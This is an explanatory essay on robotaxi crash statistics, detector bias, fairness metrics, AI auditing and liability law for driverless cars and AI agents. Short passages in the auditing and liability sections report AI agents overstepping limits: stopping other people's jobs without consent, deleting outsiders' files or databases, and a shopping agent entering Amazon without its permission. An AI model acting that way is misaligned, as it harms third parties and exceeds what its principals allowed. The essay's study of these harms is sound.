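Waymo publishes the most detailed record, covering all 271.3 million of its driverless miles. It compares its crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows below show the number of crashes that injured someone in each group. Waymo doesn't publish data on injuries to its own passengers, so the last two rows use airbag deployments as a rough substitute.

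| Crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Set off an airbag in the Waymo car | about 288 | about 13 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Set off an airbag only in another vehicle | about 149 | about 67 | 55% | 43–65% |

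Waymo reports that the reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are statistically significant but gives no confidence intervals. All the intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts with a standard method for rare events, assuming the human estimates are exact. The last row subtracts crashes in which an airbag deployed in the Waymo car from crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

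Every group did better than it would have with human drivers, so there is no sign of risk transfer between these groups, but the gains are uneven. The difference between the two airbag rows is too large to be chance, so people inside Waymo's cars seem to have gained much more than people in the vehicles that collide with them. The difference between pedestrians and motorcyclists could be chance.

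This is probably because human drivers keep running into the back of Waymo's cars. In such a crash, the airbag is more likely to go off in the car behind. Waymo reports 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, against an estimated 169 for human drivers. That is a reduction of only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections.

Independent researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found the same pattern in *Rise of the machines*. They calculated that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. So far, Waymo's cars haven't had the problem Koopman and Widen worried about, in which robotaxis brake so unexpectedly that other drivers hit them more often and the company blames the other driver each time.

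The same study provides the best outside check on the overall record. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. They read each crash report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer with injuries. The 68% is based on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes.

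IIHS did not publish separate results for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. That leaves Waymo's own analysis, whose result for pedestrians depends heavily on the estimate of how many human drivers would have injured over the same distance. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), from the American road safety regulator, estimates that crashes injured 71,635 pedestrians in 2024. At that national rate, human drivers would have injured about six pedestrians over Waymo's mileage, one fewer than Waymo did.

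Waymo's estimate of 93 is still the better comparison, because national mileage includes motorways with nobody on foot, while Waymo's figures come from city streets. Waymo also raises the injury figures for human drivers because about a third of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction for pedestrians would still be 89%. The adjustment for busy streets matters much more, so an independent analysis of pedestrian injuries would be valuable.

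### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which makes it harder to measure the danger to passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied crash reports from every American operator and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only cars with a passenger, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the original difference.

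Jang compared types of crashes, not crashes per mile, so the comparison doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage is an illusion. Waymo points out that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The fall in crashes that set off airbags is good evidence that passengers are safer too, though less direct than a count of injured passengers.

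An empty car is as dangerous to people outside it as a full one. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. If exactly half were empty everywhere, each passenger mile would take two miles of driving. The reduction per passenger mile, compared with a private car that never drives empty, would then be about 85% rather than 93% for pedestrians, and about 63% rather than 82% for motorcyclists.

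These are still large improvements, but a rate per mile doesn't show the difference. Streetsblog (2026) similarly criticizes official road statistics because the death rate can fall when people drive more, even if almost as many people die. Someone who lives on a busy street cares about the total danger from passing cars, which depends on how many there are.

### How many miles it takes to know

Deaths are much harder to measure than injuries because they are rare. Suppose pedestrians die at a true rate of r per mile. If the deaths are independent, the chance of none in n miles is

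e^(−rn)

If a fleet kills an average of r pedestrians per mile, its chance of killing none in n miles falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if the fleet drives n miles without killing a pedestrian, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n deaths per mile, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If human drivers killed 0.2 pedestrians per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 1.5 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that its rate was no higher. NHTSA counted 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024. Its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) gives 39,254 road deaths of all kinds, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. The pedestrian rate was therefore about 0.21 per 100 million miles, close to the assumed rate, and a fleet would need 1.4 billion miles. Preliminary figures from GHSA, which represents state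 highway safety offices, give a slightly lower rate for the first half of 2025, at which a fleet would need 1.6 billion miles.

Waymo has driven about a fifth of the distance needed. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to kill about 0.6 pedestrians over 271.3 million miles, and would have a 56% chance of killing none. Having no pedestrian deaths over that distance would therefore be very weak evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries.

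The required distance could be shorter in cities, where human drivers kill more pedestrians per mile. If the rate on Waymo's streets were three times the national average, about 470 million miles would be enough. At the national rate, however, a single death would raise the required distance from 1.4 billion miles to 2.2 billion. Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have a 45% chance of killing at least one pedestrian in its first 1.4 billion miles.

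Harm to smaller groups is even harder to measure. If 3% of the pedestrians who die are children, a fleet would have to drive about 47 billion miles without killing a child to show that its rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Regulators can't wait that long, so they have to rely on injuries, near misses and tests.

Injuries to pedestrians are about ten times as common as deaths, so counting them gives an answer sooner, but Koopman and Widen question how well injuries predict deaths. They warn that every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one faulty update could cause several fatal crashes before the company withdrew it. The rule of three assumes that deaths are independent, and in that case they would not be. A long record also covers many software versions, and the newest may have driven very little of the distance.

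### Do detectors miss some people more often?

If a car has trouble detecting children, researchers can find this out without waiting for crashes. They run its detection software on street photographs in which people have already marked every pedestrian, and count how many it misses.

In 2019, Martim Brandão tested 24 leading pedestrian detectors and found that all of them missed children more often than adults. The same year, Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern reported that detectors were about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. The difference remained after they accounted for the time of day and whether people were partly hidden.

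Later research supports the finding about children more strongly than the one about skin colour. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 images and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. A 2023 draft of the study also reported a gap of about 7.5 points for darker skin, but the later version's main finding is about age. The study also found that detectors missed women more often at night.

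Part of the reason may be that children are smaller and take up less of the picture. The error is just as dangerous, but sharper cameras might help, as might more photographs of children. The difference by skin colour would need another explanation, perhaps poor contrast in the dark or too few dark-skinned people in the training images.

These tests can't show how often a robotaxi would hit a child. They used single photographs, while a robotaxi's cameras record a continuous series of images, and it usually has laser and radar sensors too. Laser sensors measure shape and distance, so darker skin should affect their readings much less. If a detector misses a child in 40% of images, the chance of it missing her in ten images in a row is higher than the roughly 1 in 10,000 it would be if each miss were independent, because whatever makes her hard to detect in one image probably makes her hard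 to detect in the next.

Detectors can also miss people whom nobody thought to include in tests. In 2025, IIHS researchers reported that automatic emergency braking in two of the three ordinary car models they tested had trouble with a dummy wearing reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. But these strips make a person easier for human drivers to see.

Crash records can't yet show whether pedestrians' risk differs by age or skin colour. Waymo doesn't break down its pedestrian crashes that way, and seven crashes would be too few for a useful comparison. Companies could publish their complete systems' miss rates for children and for adults, which would be much more informative than tests of research software.

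### Why equal error rates can conflict

Even when an auditor has the error rates for two groups, it is often impossible to equalise every type of error rate. For example, an alarm system might check 1,000 patients from each group. In both groups, 60% of its alarms are right (its precision) and it misses 20% of the patients who are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 100 | 300 |
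| Ill patients found | 80 | 240 |
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 53 | 160 |
| Patients who are well | 900 | 700 |
| Share of well patients who get a false alarm | 5.9% | 22.9% |

A well patient in group B is almost four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group A, although the alarm has the same precision and the same miss rate for both. If p is the share of patients who are ill, v the precision and m the miss rate, then

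false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

So if two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the alarm produces no false positives or never detects anyone who is ill.

Forcing the false-positive rates to be equal would shift harm to group B's ill patients. If group B's rate fell to 5.9% while its precision stayed at 60%, the alarm would find only 62 of the 300 ill patients and miss 79% of them. To keep its 20% miss rate at that false-positive rate, the alarm would need 85% precision for group B, which would take a better model.

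This conflict became well known in 2016 through COMPAS, software that some American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that the scores were about equally accurate for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova then used the formula above to show that both claims could be true.

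Each measure protects different people.

| What is equal | People it protects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | People the system flags | An alarm is equally likely to be right for a patient in either group |
| Miss rate | People who need the system to act | Ill patients in both groups have the same chance of getting help |
| False-positive rate | People the system should leave alone | Well patients in both groups have the same chance of avoiding needless treatment |

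For a sepsis alarm, equal miss rates seem most important, because a missed patient may die while a false alarm usually leads to a few extra tests. For software that refers users to the police, equal false-positive rates matter more, since an innocent person could spend weeks in custody.

In content moderation, an auditor who compares miss rates for posts in two dialects groups the posts by who wrote them, but a missed threat harms its target. A filter could miss the same share of threats in both dialects and still protect women much less than men. To find this out, the auditor would have to group the threats by the target's gender.

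None of these measures helps if the system predicts the wrong outcome, like the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness.

### What auditors examine

Before putting a driverless car on the road, some companies write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. Waymo writes one for its cars and says independent analysts review its approach. A safety case can cover dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet, such as passing a stopped school bus. Koopman and Widen note that the United States doesn't require carmakers to follow the industry's own safety standards, one of which Koopman helped write. An auditor could ask for a separate argument for each type of road user, so that gains for passengers couldn't hide a greater danger to cyclists.

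Once automated cars are on the road, American regulators rely on crash reports from the companies. IIHS complains that companies don't have to report how far their cars have driven, and that only Waymo does so voluntarily. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. The federal reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt. Waymo reports harm to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, which is more than most AI audits do, but it includes people in other vehicles only in its totals.

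Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes, and Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read them. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven. The way the companies described the crashes seems to have influenced its answers, although its instructions were to consider only where the vehicles had touched. In at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the description didn't mention one. Auditors who use AI to read thousands of reports should check its answers against the recorded facts.

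Hospitals mostly check whether a model's predictions are accurate, and many don't check who bears the errors. In a survey published in 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Neither test would detect harm to a patient who waited longer because a nurse was answering someone else's false alarm. Organ allocation is an exception, because NHS Blood and Transplant publishes how many people die or become too ill for a transplant while waiting, as well as how patients do after one.

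The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess each year how their services could harm people, including children and people whose freedom of expression is at stake. Independent auditors then check whether the platforms have met their obligations. The platforms must also publish the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation in each official EU language.

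The separate figures for each official EU language could expose a problem that a worldwide average hides, such as a filter that works well in English but badly in Hungarian. But they don't have to cover Arabic, Hebrew or Burmese, the languages in which Facebook's best-known failures occurred. The error rates mostly concern posts that a platform wrongly removed. The risk assessments discuss threats that a platform missed, but the law doesn't require platforms to count the third parties harmed by them.

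Outside testing of AI agents is less developed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 widely used agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. Evaluators who test agents mostly measure what the agents can do, whether they could help with an attack and whether they obey instructions. An agent could do well on all of these tests and still harm people who aren't using it, for example by deleting their files.

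Some researchers have begun to count harm to outsiders directly. Paliskara and colleagues, for example, recorded how often agents stopped other people's jobs without consent. Nobody has an equivalent figure for agents in everyday use. The AI Incident Database names the people and companies that each incident affected, including third parties, but developers don't publish how many actions their agents take or how many of those affect other people's property, so an increase in reported incidents could mean that agents are causing harm at a higher rate, or only that more people are using them.

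## What the law forbids and who pays

Counting injuries can show that a fleet has moved risk onto cyclists, but only the law can forbid this or make somebody pay for it. The laws that limit how a car may choose between people are recent and very short. The rules on who pays are much older, and most assume that the car has a driver.

### The German commission's rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-person commission to write ethical rules for automated driving. Its members included a former constitutional judge, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Under these rules, a car must damage property or hurt an animal if that prevents injury to a person. It may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or "offset" victims against each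 other, so it can't sacrifice one person to save several.

The ban on offsetting follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not use innocent passengers as a means of saving others.

The commission nevertheless accepted that engineers might program cars to injure as few people as possible, provided this lowers every road user's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin make the same argument about glued-in windscreens, and Nida-Rümelin had spoken to the commission. Taken literally, "equally" is too strict, because the vaccination argument only requires that everyone's risk fall. Waymo's cars would fail the commission's test because some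 road users have gained much more than others.

The members could not agree on what a car should do when it is bound to hit one of two groups and everyone in both is already in danger. They thought it reasonable to save as many people as possible but asked for more research.

Their two principles about passengers can also conflict. Under the first, nobody has to give up their own life for others just because they are in a car. Under the second, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. In Kauppinen's example, a car has to either hit a sunbather or take its passenger into a ravine, so it can't satisfy both principles.

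### What became law

The German parliament wrote part of this into law in 2021 by adding section 1e to the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). An autonomous car must have a system for avoiding accidents and reducing harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not give either more weight because of personal characteristics.

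Section 1e is in force but has had little practical effect. By late April 2026, no car in Germany had the operating permit that the section governs, according to the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026).

EU Regulation 2022/1426 repeats the ban on weighting by personal characteristics and forbids cars to put the lives of people inside above the lives of people outside. A car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" also take account of how vulnerable the road users are, which is weaker than the "shall" used for the other two rules. The regulation is in force, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026 without changing these rules. The amendment lifted a limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, but only for cars that park themselves.

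Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no rule about choosing between people. It requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for safer roads overall. Koopman and Widen note that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. The principles could include such a rule, but the Act doesn't require one. The government planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

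A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives its number as 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. Neither standard determines whom a car should endanger, since competent human drivers have no agreed answer either. UN News expected the regulation to take effect about a month after adoption, but the treaty behind such regulations normally gives countries six months to object, so early 2027 seems more likely.

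### Heads, passengers and cyclists

*How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars* refers to the German Act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas, which is fair. The Act's ban on weighing personal characteristics rules out choices that hardly anyone defends, such as sparing an executive over a homeless man, but leaves most of the disputed questions open.

Germany's Road Traffic Act probably allows a car to consider how many people it would hit. The number of people in a bus isn't a personal characteristic of any of them, and a duty to reduce harm seems to favour hitting fewer people. A German court might still object if the car killed someone who was otherwise safe, because the constitutional ban on sacrificing innocent people would apply whatever the Act allowed.

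The law probably also allows the car to consider who caused the danger. Riding through a red light is an action, not a personal characteristic like age, so the responsibility term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner seems lawful.

Whether a car may favour its passenger depends on what "subordinate" means in the EU regulation. A planner that gives the passenger's life twice the weight of a cyclist's clearly breaks the rule. A planner that weighs them equally might still choose option A in the earlier four-option case, leaving the cyclist with six times the passenger's risk. Her lawyer could argue that this subordinates her life in practice, and the manufacturer could reply that the planner gave her life the same weight as anyone else's. The manufacturer's reading fits the wording better, though it gives the cyclist little protection.

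The rule works in only one direction, so it does not stop a car from favouring the people outside. The point about vulnerability encourages this for pedestrians and cyclists. Even option D, which puts nearly all the risk on the passenger, would not break the rule.

The larger gap is in ordinary driving. The EU's points about people outside the car and about vulnerability are in the regulation's part on emergencies, and the ban in section 1e applies when danger to life is unavoidable. A car that always moves half a metre away from trucks and towards cyclists may never be in either situation on any single trip. More general duties, such as keeping an appropriate distance from other road users, still apply, but they don't determine how to divide the remaining space.

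### One injured cyclist

If the law permits a choice and somebody gets hurt, the next question is who pays. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist, and her lost earnings and medical costs total €200,000.

| Rule | What she must prove | Who bears the €200,000 if nobody was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | She does |
| Strict liability | The car caused her injury | The car's owner, if the owner has the money |
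| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The car caused her injury | The insurer, and through premiums everyone it insures |

Negligence means taking less care than an ordinarily prudent person would. The rule works well when a driver hits a cyclist while looking at a phone. When the car drives itself, the cyclist has to find a careless engineer or operator, and there may not be one. The German commission compared driverless cars to airbags: a death from a faulty airbag is still a wrong, but the maker doesn't have to pay if it did everything reasonable to prevent it. Much unavoidable risk remains even when everyone has been reasonably careful, so a negligence rule leaves that risk with the victim.

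Negligence law also works badly when victims can be identified only statistically. In the invented fleet that moved closer to the kerb, cyclist deaths rose from six a year to nine, so the chance that the new lane position caused any given death is one in three. A court that requires each family to show that the policy more likely than not caused the death would reject all nine claims, even though the policy caused three of the deaths.

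Germany combines strict liability with insurance, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. A vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, pays for harm the vehicle causes, except in events like natural disasters. Software faults don't normally fall under this exception. Every car must be insured, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The families of all nine cyclists could therefore claim without knowing anything about the lane position. For harm caused by automated driving, the limit on the keeper's liability for injuries is €10 million, twice the usual amount. Victims can also ask the keeper of an autonomous car for its stored data if they need it for a claim.

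The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This often fails, because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. The cyclist gets her €200,000, but the company that chose the lane position may pay nothing. Under a 2018 law, insurers in Britain similarly pay first and then pursue whoever was at fault.

### Charging whoever can prevent the harm

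In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a better sensor would cost €40 per car and prevent an average of €100 in injuries to cyclists over the car's life. Cyclists could prevent the same injuries by taking longer routes, at a cost of €300 in lost time. The manufacturer saves €40 by leaving the sensor out if cyclists bear their own losses, but it saves €60 by fitting the sensor if it has to pay for the injuries.

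This is a good argument for charging manufacturers, since passengers can do almost nothing to prevent a crash. Insurance can have the same effect less directly, if insurers charge more for a dangerous model and buyers avoid it. The argument also applies to AI agents, because users have little reason to spend time confirming an agent's actions unless they expect to pay for strangers' losses.

The argument depends on the payment matching the harm. No payment makes up for a death, and courts often award less for killing someone without dependants than for an injury that requires lifelong care. Suppose a company expects to pay €300,000 for a death and €2 million for a severe disability. A 1% chance of killing a cyclist then costs it €3,000 on average, and a 0.2% chance of disabling her costs €4,000. A planner that minimised the company's payments would choose the 1% chance of killing her over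 the 0.2% chance of disabling her.

Compensation for lost earnings causes a similar problem, because injuring a banker costs more than injuring a cleaner. Section 1e forbids a car from weighing lives by personal characteristics, but a company that wanted to reduce its payments would have a reason to test new software in poorer neighbourhoods. So regulators also need to limit the risk, particularly the risk of death, instead of relying on compensation costs to make companies reduce it.

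### Sharing the cost among users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reach their proposal by rejecting other ways of holding people responsible. They begin with manufacturers. They would limit manufacturers' legal liability if full liability would stop the development of cars that save lives, but they would not remove it, because manufacturers need a reason to improve their cars. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous design to save money, as Ford did with the Pinto, should still pay.

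They then consider a duty on the user to watch the road and intervene. They find this acceptable as long as people can actually prevent crashes, but doubt that anyone could stay alert long enough. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. At that rate, someone who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year would have one about every 97 years on average. They argue that if a user had no real chance to prevent a death, it would be a kind of defamation for the state to blame that user's inattention.

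The remaining option is to make users pay without claiming they did anything wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would divide the cost of all crashes among all users of properly maintained automated cars, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend partly on distance driven. If a million users shared the cost of 50 injuries like the cyclist's, each would pay €10 a year. If only the users whose cars crashed had to pay, those 50 would each pay €200,000.

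Their proposal is fair between users, and it pays the cyclist even if nobody was careless. But a flat charge gives no one a reason to choose a safer car. A user whose car leaves cyclists plenty of room would pay the same €10 as one whose car squeezes past them. Setting the charge separately for each model would largely fix this, as would letting the fund recover money from manufacturers whose cars crash too often.

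### Whom people hold responsible

Ordinary people may not share Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's view that a user whose car crashes was just unlucky. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants. They described a vehicle injuring a pedestrian and varied whether its user was the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a robotaxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of these users could control the vehicle, and the injury was always the same.

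Participants held users of driverless cars more responsible than taxi passengers. The result was the same in China and South Korea, whether or not participants imagined themselves as the user, and whether or not the user was in the car. Participants expected users of driverless cars to have foreseen the possible consequences of using one, but did not think they had more control than taxi passengers.

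This resembles Kauppinen's condition that people are responsible for a risk only if they could have known about it. But people know that ordinary taxis sometimes hit pedestrians too, so it isn't obvious why a robotaxi passenger should have foreseen more. The difference may fade as robotaxis become familiar. The experiments also measured how responsible participants held the user, not whether they would make the user pay. They are a reason to explain publicly that paying into a shared fund is not an admission of guilt, but only a weak reason to charge the individual user.

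### Claims against the company

An injured person can also claim directly against the manufacturer. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Such claims are about to become easier in the EU, where member states must write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software counted as a product, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that it now clearly does. A court can also presume a defect if the system's complexity makes proving one excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

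The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A car sold earlier stays under the old rules unless someone later modifies it so heavily that it counts as a new product. The victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A cyclist could argue that a car is defective if it exposes her to six times the risk its passenger faces. The manufacturer could answer that every other option would have caused more deaths, and the directive doesn't settle who is right.

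For AI agents, the directive's main limit is the kind of loss it covers. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not the loss of data used for professional purposes or purely financial losses. Someone whose family photos an agent deleted could claim, but the colleague who lost her research recordings could not, and neither could a car-rental business that lost two days' trade because an agent had deleted its supplier's database.

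The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. People whose losses the product rules don't cover therefore depend on each country's ordinary fault law, which usually requires them to prove what happened inside a system they can't inspect.

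Courts have begun to divide responsibility between companies and users. In 2019 a Tesla hit two people standing beside a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was looking for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a Miami jury put the harm at $129 million and assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. Autopilot requires a person to supervise it, so the verdict doesn't show how a jury would treat a car with nobody at the wheel.

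Decisions about chatbots and agents have mostly involved smaller harms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a customer after its chatbot gave the customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is closer to the problem of outsiders. Perplexity's agent shopped on Amazon for its users, and Amazon objected. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop, finding that the agent likely had users' permission to enter their accounts but lacked Amazon's permission. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If other courts follow the judge's reasoning, a user's consent will not excuse an agent that interferes with someone else's system.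 But the volunteers who run a small programming wiki, unlike Amazon, probably can't afford to sue.

### Harms nobody pays for

Many people harmed by the errors of AI systems get no compensation. In the United States, a law known as Section 230 generally protects a platform both when it removes a lawful post and when it leaves up another user's threat, so neither the post's author nor the threat's target can usually get compensation. In the EU, people can complain to the platform and then to an independent dispute body. They can seek compensation only if the platform broke its legal obligations, and a mistake by a reasonably accurate filter may not count as a breach. Few people would sue over one lost post anyway, because a lawyer would cost far more than the post was worth to them.

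A hospital that follows a reasonable ranking has not been careless, so a patient who moves down the queue has no claim, even if they die waiting. If the hospital has been careless, the patient may still be unable to prove that it made the difference. In 2005 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against Malcolm Gregg, whose doctor's mistake had delayed his cancer treatment and cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He received nothing for the lost chance because he would probably not have been cured anyway. Under that rule, if a hospital's faulty software did the same to 100 patients, about 17 of them would miss out on a cure, and the hospital might not have to compensate any of them. France and some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance, which here would mean paying each patient 17% of the value of a cure.
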